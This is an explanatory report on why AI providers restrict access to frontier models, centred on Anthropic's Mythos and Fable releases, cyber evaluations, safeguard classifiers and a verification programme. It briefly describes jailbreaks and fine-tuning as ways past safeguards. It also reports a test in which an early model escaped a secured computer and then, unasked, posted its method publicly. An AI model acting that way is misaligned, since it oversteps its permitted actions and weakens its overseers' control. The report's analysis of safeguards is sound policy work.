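# Restricted access to frontier AI models: why providers limit releases, and what that means for responsible use, fairness and accountability

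## What does it mean to restrict access to an AI model?

Restricting access to an AI model, also called gating, means offering the model, or some of its abilities, only to users the provider has approved. Most commercial chatbots and coding assistants are instead generally available, meaning that any paying or registered customer can use them without being vetted individually. Since April 2026, however, two leading American developers have kept some of their strongest systems off general sale. Anthropic offers its Mythos models to approved partners, and OpenAI runs a programme that gives qualifying security professionals more cybersecurity abilities than the public gets.

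### The model and its gateway

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. A developer can let other people use the model by giving them the file, or by keeping the file on its own servers and answering requests over the internet. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compared the second arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building. The building's owner can still cancel the card after issuing it.

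The gateway is the service through which requests reach the model. It may be the developer's own app, a cloud platform that resells access, or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests. The provider can control use of the model there because every request has to pass through it. Users log in, so the provider knows which account sent a request and can require proof of the account holder's identity. Software can check the request before it reaches the model, and the answer before it reaches the user. The provider can log both, cap the number of requests and close an account. It can also tighten the rules for everyone quickly, without users having to install anything.

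People can get around a gateway. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that a provider cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their passwords or screens. A user can also collect many of the model's answers and train a second model on them to imitate the first, which is one reason Shevlane suggests a quota on queries.

### Five ways to release a model

The most restrictive option is to use the model only inside the company that developed it. The company can record everything the model does, and can retrain it or switch it off at will. Outsiders may not know the model exists, so they cannot check how well the company uses that control.

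A company can limit a model to a few invited partners. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of models to which it applies extra rules, lists Claude Mythos 5.2 as open only to approved partners. With so few users, a provider can know who each one is, investigate unusual use and end one partner's access without affecting the others. But it cannot take back answers the model has already given, so if a partner has used the model to find a flaw in widely used software, the partner will still know about the flaw after losing access.

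A provider can also give access to verified customers, a larger group than a handful of partners. Anyone may apply, the provider checks who they are and what they want the model for, and those who pass get abilities that stay blocked for everyone else. A standing scheme like this is called a trusted-access programme. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes OpenAI's, which has several tiers. The provider can still log use and adjust or revoke access, but it knows these customers less well than it knows partners, so it must rely more on paperwork and automated monitoring.

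Under general availability with safeguards, the provider no longer vets customers, but they still use the model through a gateway. Any customer can use Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, through Anthropic's own applications or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The provider can still watch for abuse, update its filters and ban accounts, though bans are less effective when a banned user can return under another name. It can also withdraw the whole model, but that would break the products of every business that had built on it.

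A provider loses control of a model when it releases the weights openly. Once anyone can download the file, the developer cannot see what people do with it, change their copies or get them back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, adds that users can get past the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer has no way to watch for breaches. Sharing the file only with selected people gives weak protection, since they can pass it on. Weights can also leak before a planned release. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

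In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) gave an example of how a gateway can help. The company and Microsoft had detected state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and had disrupted their operations. If the hackers had possessed the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. OpenAI makes its money from gateways, so it had an interest in making this point, but the technical point still holds.

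In a staged release, the provider widens access in steps and uses the time between them to test the model, add safeguards or let others prepare. A company that starts with a few partners can always widen access later, but it cannot take the weights back once it has published them. This is probably the best general argument for starting small with a model whose risks nobody has measured yet.

### Restricting a model, an ability or an output

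A provider can restrict access to a whole model, which is the bluntest option, or sell the model to everyone and block some of what it can do. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The public got Claude Fable 5, with the safeguards in place. When a Fable 5 user asks about certain topics, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

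Safeguard classifiers make this split possible. They are separate programs that inspect requests and answers and block or redirect the ones they rate as dangerous. Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and sometimes flag harmless content. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious, knowing that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

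Much of the difficulty comes from dual use. The same skill can find a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it, and the two requests can look identical. A classifier has little to assess beyond the words of the request, whereas a provider that vets users can also consider who is asking. Shevlane noted that even a system designed for purely beneficial purposes can become harmful if someone modifies it.

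Some people try to get past the filter with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block, such as presenting a forbidden request as fiction. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Anthropic tested its classifiers against extensive attacks before the launch. More broadly, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that defences were improving, but skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. A provider that fears even a single serious misuse therefore has reason to vet users as well as filter topics.

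Filtering also conflicts with privacy. Some customers, especially those under strict confidentiality rules, want zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store their prompts and answers. But some misuse shows up only as a pattern across many requests, which a provider cannot look for without records. Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default for the models on its list, including when a customer uses them through another company's cloud. It has offered eligible customers of the Fable models a temporary exception, under which the real-time classifiers still run.

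Finally, a developer can keep the model to itself and share only its results. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind did this early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when it gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions of the virus's protein structures without building a service for querying the model. Similarly, a security team could run a model over a piece of software and send the software's maintainers a list of flaws. Sharing only results prevents outsiders from using the model for other purposes, but it also prevents them from asking questions the developer did not think of.

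### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 with its language model GPT-2. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it announced that it would withhold the full model for fear of malicious use and publish a much smaller one. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, after the computer security practice of keeping quiet about a flaw until someone has had time to fix it. By May, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI was describing a "staged release". The first version was 8% of the full model's size, and another was about a quarter. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November.

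OpenAI and outside researchers used the nine months to study GPT-2's risks. Partners at Cornell University asked people to score the credibility of its text out of 10. The full model got 6.91, the next size down 6.72 and a smaller one 6.07. The small difference between the top two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, which it considered too low to rely on alone.

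With the final release, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its follow-up report concluded that the staged release and the research partnerships were both worth repeating. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that delay prevents harm, because GPT-2 may simply have been too weak to be worth misusing, and larger language models had been released by November anyway. The episode did show that a developer can learn useful things during a pause if it gives outsiders enough access to do the research.

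OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3 in June 2020. It kept the weights private and offered the model through an API, at first in a private beta with a waitlist. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the income would pay for its research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and the company could respond to misuse by adjusting access later. Only the last reason concerns safety. Customers needed approval, and their applications had to pass a review before going live. OpenAI asked who would use each application and how open-ended it was. It considered a tool that let anyone produce unlimited text on any subject riskier than one with a narrow task.

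Demand for the API far exceeded the access OpenAI granted. By September 2020, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020), and it kept a waitlist until November 2021. It said it could remove the waitlist because of progress on safeguards, including a free content filter, monitoring for misuse and models that followed instructions better (OpenAI, 2021). Providers that restrict access still promise to widen it once they have built safeguards.

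### The theory of structured access

Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, turned this practice into a theory. Structured access, as he defines it, requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use a system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. The release of GPT-2 did not qualify, because OpenAI had given out smaller versions that were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone who downloaded one could retrain it.

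His main argument is that withholding information works badly for a dual-use technology. No partial release of a file or blueprint tells people enough to do good with it but too little to do harm. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code, which produces text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full use of it. A gateway allows finer distinctions, because the provider can judge individual requests and users and revise its judgement later.

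An obvious objection to restricting access is that it leaves decisions with the developer, which has products to sell. Shevlane replied that open release does not make control of the technology democratic either, because it lets each person use a model but gives them no say in how others use it. Shevlane also argued that wide availability does not necessarily help the weak. Selling handcuffs openly, for example, would not spread the power of arrest, since only the police may lawfully use them. Both points are fair, but neither shows that company-controlled access is any more democratic than open release. Shevlane accepted that governments or independent bodies need to set rules for how companies control access.

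Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gave that worry more weight. She laid out six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable and fully open. More open releases make it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system but harder to control the risks, while more closed ones concentrate power in a few rich companies. She charted the main systems from 2018 to 2022 and found that the more powerful language models, especially those of large companies, tended to be closed, and that closed releases had become more common since GPT-2.

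### Giving defenders a head start

Until OpenAI's 2024 comment, the debate was mostly about whom to keep out. The company suggested that if a model posed severe security risks, critical infrastructure operators might get it early so they could strengthen their defences before everyone else had it.

Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon named this idea "differential access" in a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It means shaping access to AI's cyber abilities to give defenders a greater advantage over attackers. One of their proposals was for AI developers to form a small coalition with organisations whose software many others depend on, such as Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. The coalition would use AI to find and patch flaws first. All three organisations were partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a small group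 of organisations access to Mythos in April 2026.

Restricted access gives defenders time to fix the flaws a model finds before attackers have the same ability. They need that time because AI has become much faster at finding flaws, while patching is still slow because developers must test each fix in case it breaks something else. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a quarantine. They acknowledge that it delays useful products, makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims about its own model, and creates a divide between those who have access and those who do not.

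Ee and Kraprayoon also give a rough estimate of how long the head start can last. Open-weight models have tended to trail the best closed ones by about eight months, so the same abilities will probably reach everyone before long, whatever the leading companies decide. Even during that time, access alone does little for a hospital or water utility that has no staff to run the model and test the patches. They therefore want governments to pay for ready-made defensive tools, and for engineers to install them at organizations with little or no security staff.

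## Why did Anthropic hold back Mythos?

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026. On April 7, it announced the model and said it would not go on general sale. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

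On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the group. Many came from industries that the first group had mostly lacked, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

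A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and restricted access to Claude Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists both at $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. On June 12, a US government directive forced Anthropic to suspend both models temporarily.

Anthropic reported that the next models, version 5.1, matched or beat Mythos 5 on its internal cybersecurity tests. It also relaxed one limit, so that Fable 5.1 could search source code for vulnerabilities. On October 6 it moved the Glasswing partners into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, to which any security team can apply. Version 5.2 followed on November 9. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another price cut, to $8 and $40, and invited biomedical researchers as well as security teams to apply for access to Mythos. Three weeks later Anthropic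 paused the general release of new frontier models.

Anthropic therefore kept the whole model from the public only between April and June. Since then, anyone has been able to buy access to the same underlying model, and Anthropic has restricted only what it can do in a few dangerous fields.

### Anthropic's argument

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the long report on testing that accompanied the announcement, the company wrote that it had withheld the model "largely" because of its cybersecurity skills. Together with the Glasswing announcement, the report gives an argument with four premises:

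1. Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks.
2. If anyone could buy access, some people would use the model to do serious damage.
3. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably stop them.
4. Other developers would soon have similar models, and defenders could use the time until then to repair important software.

The first three premises are reasons not to sell the model openly, but they would be equally good reasons not to release it to anyone. The fourth explains why Anthropic still gave it to a selected group.

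Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction. The company stated in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. Under the policy, it had assessed four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, a model acting against its developers' intentions, and AI greatly speeding up research in sensitive fields, including AI itself. Anthropic updated its latest risk report on these dangers and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Oddly, hacking, the danger it took most seriously in practice, was not one of the four. By its own reading of the policy, Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to everyone, and it can loosen the restriction later without breaking a rule.

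Anthropic's main reason for holding the model back was not fear of what it might do by itself, although there was some cause for worry. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic rated the risk from such behaviour as very low but higher than for earlier models. Its own staff were by then using the model widely.

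### Was Mythos Preview really so much better?

An attacker needs both a flaw in a program and an exploit, a working way to take advantage of that flaw. Earlier models could often find flaws but rarely exploit them. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that exploits had worried Anthropic most in its internal testing. Mythos Preview could build the pieces of an attack and join them into a complete one.

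The clearest comparison used Firefox. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits.

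Mythos Preview achieved its 181 successes against an engine running without the browser's sandbox, which normally contains an attack, and without several other defences. Almost all of them relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed, so they were not 181 separate ways into Firefox. When Anthropic removed those two bugs and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different bugs, a large improvement on Opus 4.6, which could exploit only one, and unreliably.

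Carlini and colleagues also ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. They graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs.

Older tests had become too easy to show how much Mythos Preview had improved. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, it solved all 35 that Anthropic ran in each of ten tries. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Someone who saw only these scores could reasonably have thought the model was a moderate improvement.

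Anthropic ran all of these tests itself, on a model that few outsiders could try. The best check comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

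AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the company network simulation in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, based on industrial equipment, which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company network simulation in three of ten attempts, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, but OpenAI was not far behind.

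Part of the dispute over whether Anthropic exaggerated Mythos's cyber capabilities stems from differences in testing. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, the version given to Glasswing partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics who saw no difference between the two models had relied on tests of the earlier, weaker Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

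Most of Epoch AI's benchmarks measure how well models exploit flaws, however, and the evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding them is weaker. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had already checked their code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The security startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this does not show that the small models would have found the flaws unaided. Glasswing also brought a lot of new money into the search, so Epoch AI could not tell how many of the discoveries came from a better model and how many from more searching.

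Anthropic's claim to have found "thousands" of serious flaws also rested partly on extrapolation. By April, professional reviewers had checked 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Those are good results, and Epoch AI thought a low false-alarm rate might be one of the model's advantages, because people have to check every report. For most of the other reports, Anthropic had only the model's own rating.

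### From ability to harm

Selling a model that is good at writing exploits is dangerous only if attackers want it and it helps them against real targets. Criminals would almost certainly want it, since cyberattacks are profitable. Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model overnight to find a way to take over a computer remotely, and had a working exploit by morning. If that is typical, general release would have helped unskilled attackers as well as skilled ones.

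It is less clear how well the model would do against real targets. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders watching, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The model also started with access to the network, which an attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies, but could not say whether well-defended ones were at risk. Sceptics pointed out that the launch of GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe. This is a reasonable objection to the most alarming predictions, but it applies less to the version of Mythos Preview that the partners received, which was considerably better at exploits.

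The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, expected "chaos" if anyone with a credit card could have used the model, because it would have given attackers new ways into almost all software. This probably goes too far, since an exploit for one program does not give an attacker control of a whole company. But Anthropic's reports support the worry, because more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed on April 7. Anyone with the model could have found many of these flaws before they were fixed. The case for waiting was therefore strongest in the first few months, and it did not depend on the model defeating every defence.

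### Were the safeguards really not ready?

In April, Anthropic said it needed better tools to detect and block the most dangerous answers, and would try new ones first on a less risky Opus model. It monitored the Glasswing partners' use without blocking anything, because a filter strict enough for the public would have interfered with their defensive work.

The timing in June is harder to explain. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On June 9 it announced that its safeguards were robust enough and released Fable 5. The engineering probably didn't change much in those seven days.

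The most plausible explanation is that Anthropic accepted less precise safeguards. On June 2 it had said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise. The filters it released a week later were strong but imprecise, a tradeoff Anthropic openly accepted to release the model sooner. Outside testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of trying, although AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial.

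If this is right, the claim that safeguards were not ready was partly a judgement about how much inconvenience the public would accept. Anthropic might have been able to release a heavily filtered version somewhat earlier. But in April it had not yet tried the new filters on a less capable model, and a mistake with Mythos Preview would have done serious harm.

### How long would the advantage last?

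In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Epoch AI's trend line implies a similar timescale. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, an ordinary leading model should have caught up by about November.

At least one apparently did. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and 61.7% for Anthropic's own Mythos 5.1 on tests of complete cyberattacks. The companies used different tasks, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the prediction was about right and that Anthropic could delay the spread of these abilities by months at most.

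A delay is only useful if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Carlini and colleagues compared language models to fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Developers now routinely use fuzzers to find their own bugs, although some people initially feared the tools would mainly help attackers, who did use them. The researchers expected powerful models to help defenders more in the long run, because developers could fix bugs before releasing new code, but thought attackers might gain more in the short run if AI companies were careless about release. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a fuzzer only finds crashes, while Mythos Preview can also write the attack.

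### How biology became a second reason

In April, the risk of biological weapons played little part in the decision. Anthropic already treated its models as able to help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, and it applied filters for that reason. But it judged that Mythos Preview could not give expert teams the much greater help they would need to make new ones. Anthropic expected the risk of new weapons to stay low even if it sold the model to everyone, though it said this was substantially uncertain.

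By June, Anthropic was less sure. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concluded that Mythos 5 still fell short of the company's threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts and raise their chances of success.

The strongest evidence came from an exercise with a harmless goal. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all of the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without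 AI.

Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 could make up for missing expertise, but six pairs are a very small sample. The result suggests that specialists gained no visible advantage from their training when everyone had Mythos 5. It does not show how the generalists would have done without the model, and the time saved is the graders' estimate.

Other results were less worrying. Five teams of three tried to use the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Expert testers reported that the model was good at combining published knowledge but rarely produced new ideas, and that it would carry out a plan even after identifying a flaw in it.

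Anthropic's public announcement gave more prominence to a test with viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The models had to predict which of 1,000 altered virus shells would assemble properly, and Mythos 5 beat a specialised protein model by reasoning alone. But every Anthropic model tested from Sonnet 4.6 onwards also beat it, so this result cannot by itself explain why the company became more cautious in June. Unlike the other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 still made accurate predictions when the researchers also gave it potentially misleading training data.

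The threshold also changed between the two reports. In April, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" a capable group develop new weapons. Anthropic admitted that many models already met this definition if it was read literally, and said it would probably revise the wording. By June, a model had to be able to replace the scarce experts such a group would otherwise have to recruit. The new definition is clearer but harder to meet, so the statement that Mythos 5 stayed below the threshold is less reassuring than it sounds.

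Anthropic restricted the model's biology skills more than its threshold required, as it had done with hacking in April. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, and the company planned to let a small number of vetted researchers use the full abilities.

### Other possible motives

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to limit access. A shortage of chips may have contributed to its decision in April not to release Mythos Preview to the public, and Anthropic may have presented that shortage as caution. Mythos Preview was expensive, and when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that demand would be hard to predict, included Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, and promised to restore it when capacity allowed. But a shortage cannot explain the restriction since June. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 at the same price, so restricting it saves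 little computing power. The Fable 5 release also shows that when computing power is short, Anthropic charges by use and limits what subscribers get, but does not ask customers to prove that they are cyberdefenders.

Anthropic may also have held back Mythos for publicity. Calling a product too dangerous to sell is good advertising, especially when few people can check the claim. OpenAI faced similar suspicions over GPT-2 in 2019. But as thezvi pointed out, OpenAI had acted out of general caution about a technology whose effects it did not understand, while Anthropic could name a specific danger. AISI's tests and Epoch AI's index confirm that the danger was more than a marketing claim, but they don't rule out publicity as a motive. Anthropic probably benefited from the attention, and its claims about finding flaws went further than the independent evidence.

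A company might also restrict a model to stop competitors from training imitations on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts at this for developers in authoritarian countries, and Fable 5 has a filter against it. Another filter limits help with building advanced AI models. Anthropic says it is concerned that others would build dangerous systems without proper safeguards, but both filters also protect its lead. Copying was probably not the main worry, though, because Anthropic released Fable 5 worldwide after two months. In the great majority of sessions, users got essentially the performance of Mythos 5, and competitors could learn a great deal from that.

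Finally, Anthropic could have been creating a premium product for large companies. The April price fits this, and a restricted programme gives Anthropic close relationships with some of the richest technology firms. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.2 in Claude Security, its product for finding and fixing flaws. But the company provided much of the early use for free, and since June it has charged the same for Mythos as for Fable. A seller trying to profit from exclusivity would normally charge more for the exclusive version.

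The danger of misuse explains the June split better than any of these motives. Anthropic put most of the model on sale and held back the abilities it had described as dangerous. This is good evidence that misuse was its main concern, though it may have had other reasons too. Its reasons for holding the model back during the first two months are harder to separate.

### The pause on general release

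On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a broader restriction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which describes three separate measures. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It has also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment (making the model reliably act as its developers intend). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on making AI more capable.

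Only the first of these concerns access, and it is narrower than the word "pause" might suggest. It applies only to the general release of new frontier models. It does not withdraw Fable 5.2 or other models already on sale, and Anthropic could still offer a new model to vetted users, as it did with Mythos Preview. The company continues smaller-scale research during the training delay, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

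Amodei's reasons were much broader than those Anthropic gave in April. He argued that AI was overtaking people in one field after another and that progress had sped up, so developers needed to slow down enough to handle the risks. He rejected a complete halt as neither possible nor desirable. He wrote that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the world would lose great benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

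He presented the measures as first steps towards rules he wants in law. His proposal would require developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside their companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He hopes competitors will follow Anthropic's example, because companies compete for staff and customers who care about safety. He admitted that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up everyone else.

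In April, Anthropic restricted one model because of what its researchers had seen it do. The November pause covers future models before the public knows what they can do. Until there is a law like the one Amodei proposes, the pause is voluntary, and Anthropic will decide for itself when its filters are good enough, as it did with Fable 5 in June.

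## How do providers check and control who uses a restricted model?

Anthropic and OpenAI both check customers before giving them access to extra abilities, and then monitor what those customers do. The first check sets the account's level of access. Software then inspects each request, and how strictly it does so depends on that level.

### The path of a request

Suppose an analyst at a bank wants Claude to confirm a suspected flaw in the bank's own software. The bank needs a paid account, and one of its administrators must apply to the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's trusted-access programme for security work. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the bank must give its legal name, address and business registration number, and the administrator must prove their identity. If Anthropic approves the application, it grants the bank one of three tiers of access.

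Approval takes effect only after the administrator assigns the tier to a workspace or staff role and adds the analyst to it. Colleagues outside that group keep the ordinary safeguards, even though the company is approved.

When the analyst sends a request, the gateway can use the login to determine which safeguards apply, and classifiers inspect the request. On the Fable models, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's message is harmless. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was also introducing "probes", which monitor Claude's internal activity and flag possible misuse while Claude is writing.

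If the classifiers find nothing that the tier forbids, the model answers. If the analyst had no approval and were using Fable instead, a request to build an exploit would go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the app then shows a notice, labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it, and stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the flagged message is still in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. Requests about biology, chemistry and some kinds of AI development go to the newer Opus 5. If someone tries to extract Fable's hidden reasoning, no model answers.

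Developers who use the API have to set up this redirection themselves. Until they do, their software gets a response marked as successful, with a code showing why the model stopped.

Anthropic tries to disrupt coordinated attacks on its filters by charging for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. It charges for blocked requests in biology, AI development and distillation, where its filters make the fewest mistakes, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage.

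Anthropic then stores the exchange in its 30-day records. It logs each time staff view them and has promised not to train models on them. By default, the Cyber Verification Program also requires that a person can review the flags its automated systems raise. Honest customers lose some privacy because of this record-keeping and review.

Anthropic has designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for large customers that cannot accept such storage, and is introducing the system in phases. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage, automated monitoring still runs on them, and the customer does any human review by default. This should work reasonably well against a rogue employee, but less well against a dishonest company, because the company would be reviewing its own conduct.

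### One model with different safeguards

Fable and Mythos can be the same model because they differ mainly in the software around it. Anthropic told developers that Mythos 5 lacked Fable 5's classifiers. Since version 5.1, Mythos has had more permissive safeguards, which Anthropic adjusts to each approved customer's work. Anthropic can therefore give a customer more abilities without training a second model.

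Safeguards can affect test scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. When a task triggered Fable's safeguards, an Opus model did it instead, which probably accounts for most of the gap. Anthropic reported a difference of less than one percentage point between the 5.2 versions of the two models on a test of scientific work.

Redirecting a request to a weaker model is safer than asking Fable to answer it cautiously, because a user cannot persuade a model to do something beyond its ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it received. Newer Opus models are much stronger. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on Anthropic's test of complete cyberattacks, higher than Mythos 5.1. This probably explains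 why hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8, and why Opus 5.5 needs strict filters of its own.

Keeping the filters separate from the model also lets Anthropic adjust them without retraining it. In August, Anthropic updated Fable's biology filter, which now blocks harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often than at launch. It let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws but continued to redirect requests for penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), writing exploits, and scanning compiled programs. Anthropic can also match the filters to each model's abilities. SecurityWeek reported that the company expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5.

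Fable still has all the abilities of Mythos, so users could misuse them if the filters fail. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse harmful requests, which provides some protection without the filters. In tests of malicious coding and computer use, Mythos 5.1 refused about as often as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. But Mythos writes exploits for approved testers, so it cannot have been trained to refuse all such requests, and much of the protection depends on the filters.

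### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts, but the company's filters interfere with most other security work. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how Anthropic replaced a single level of approval with three tiers. All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so a higher tier loosens the filters but does not provide a stronger model.

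| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
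| Main evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Also proof of a record in security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
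| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
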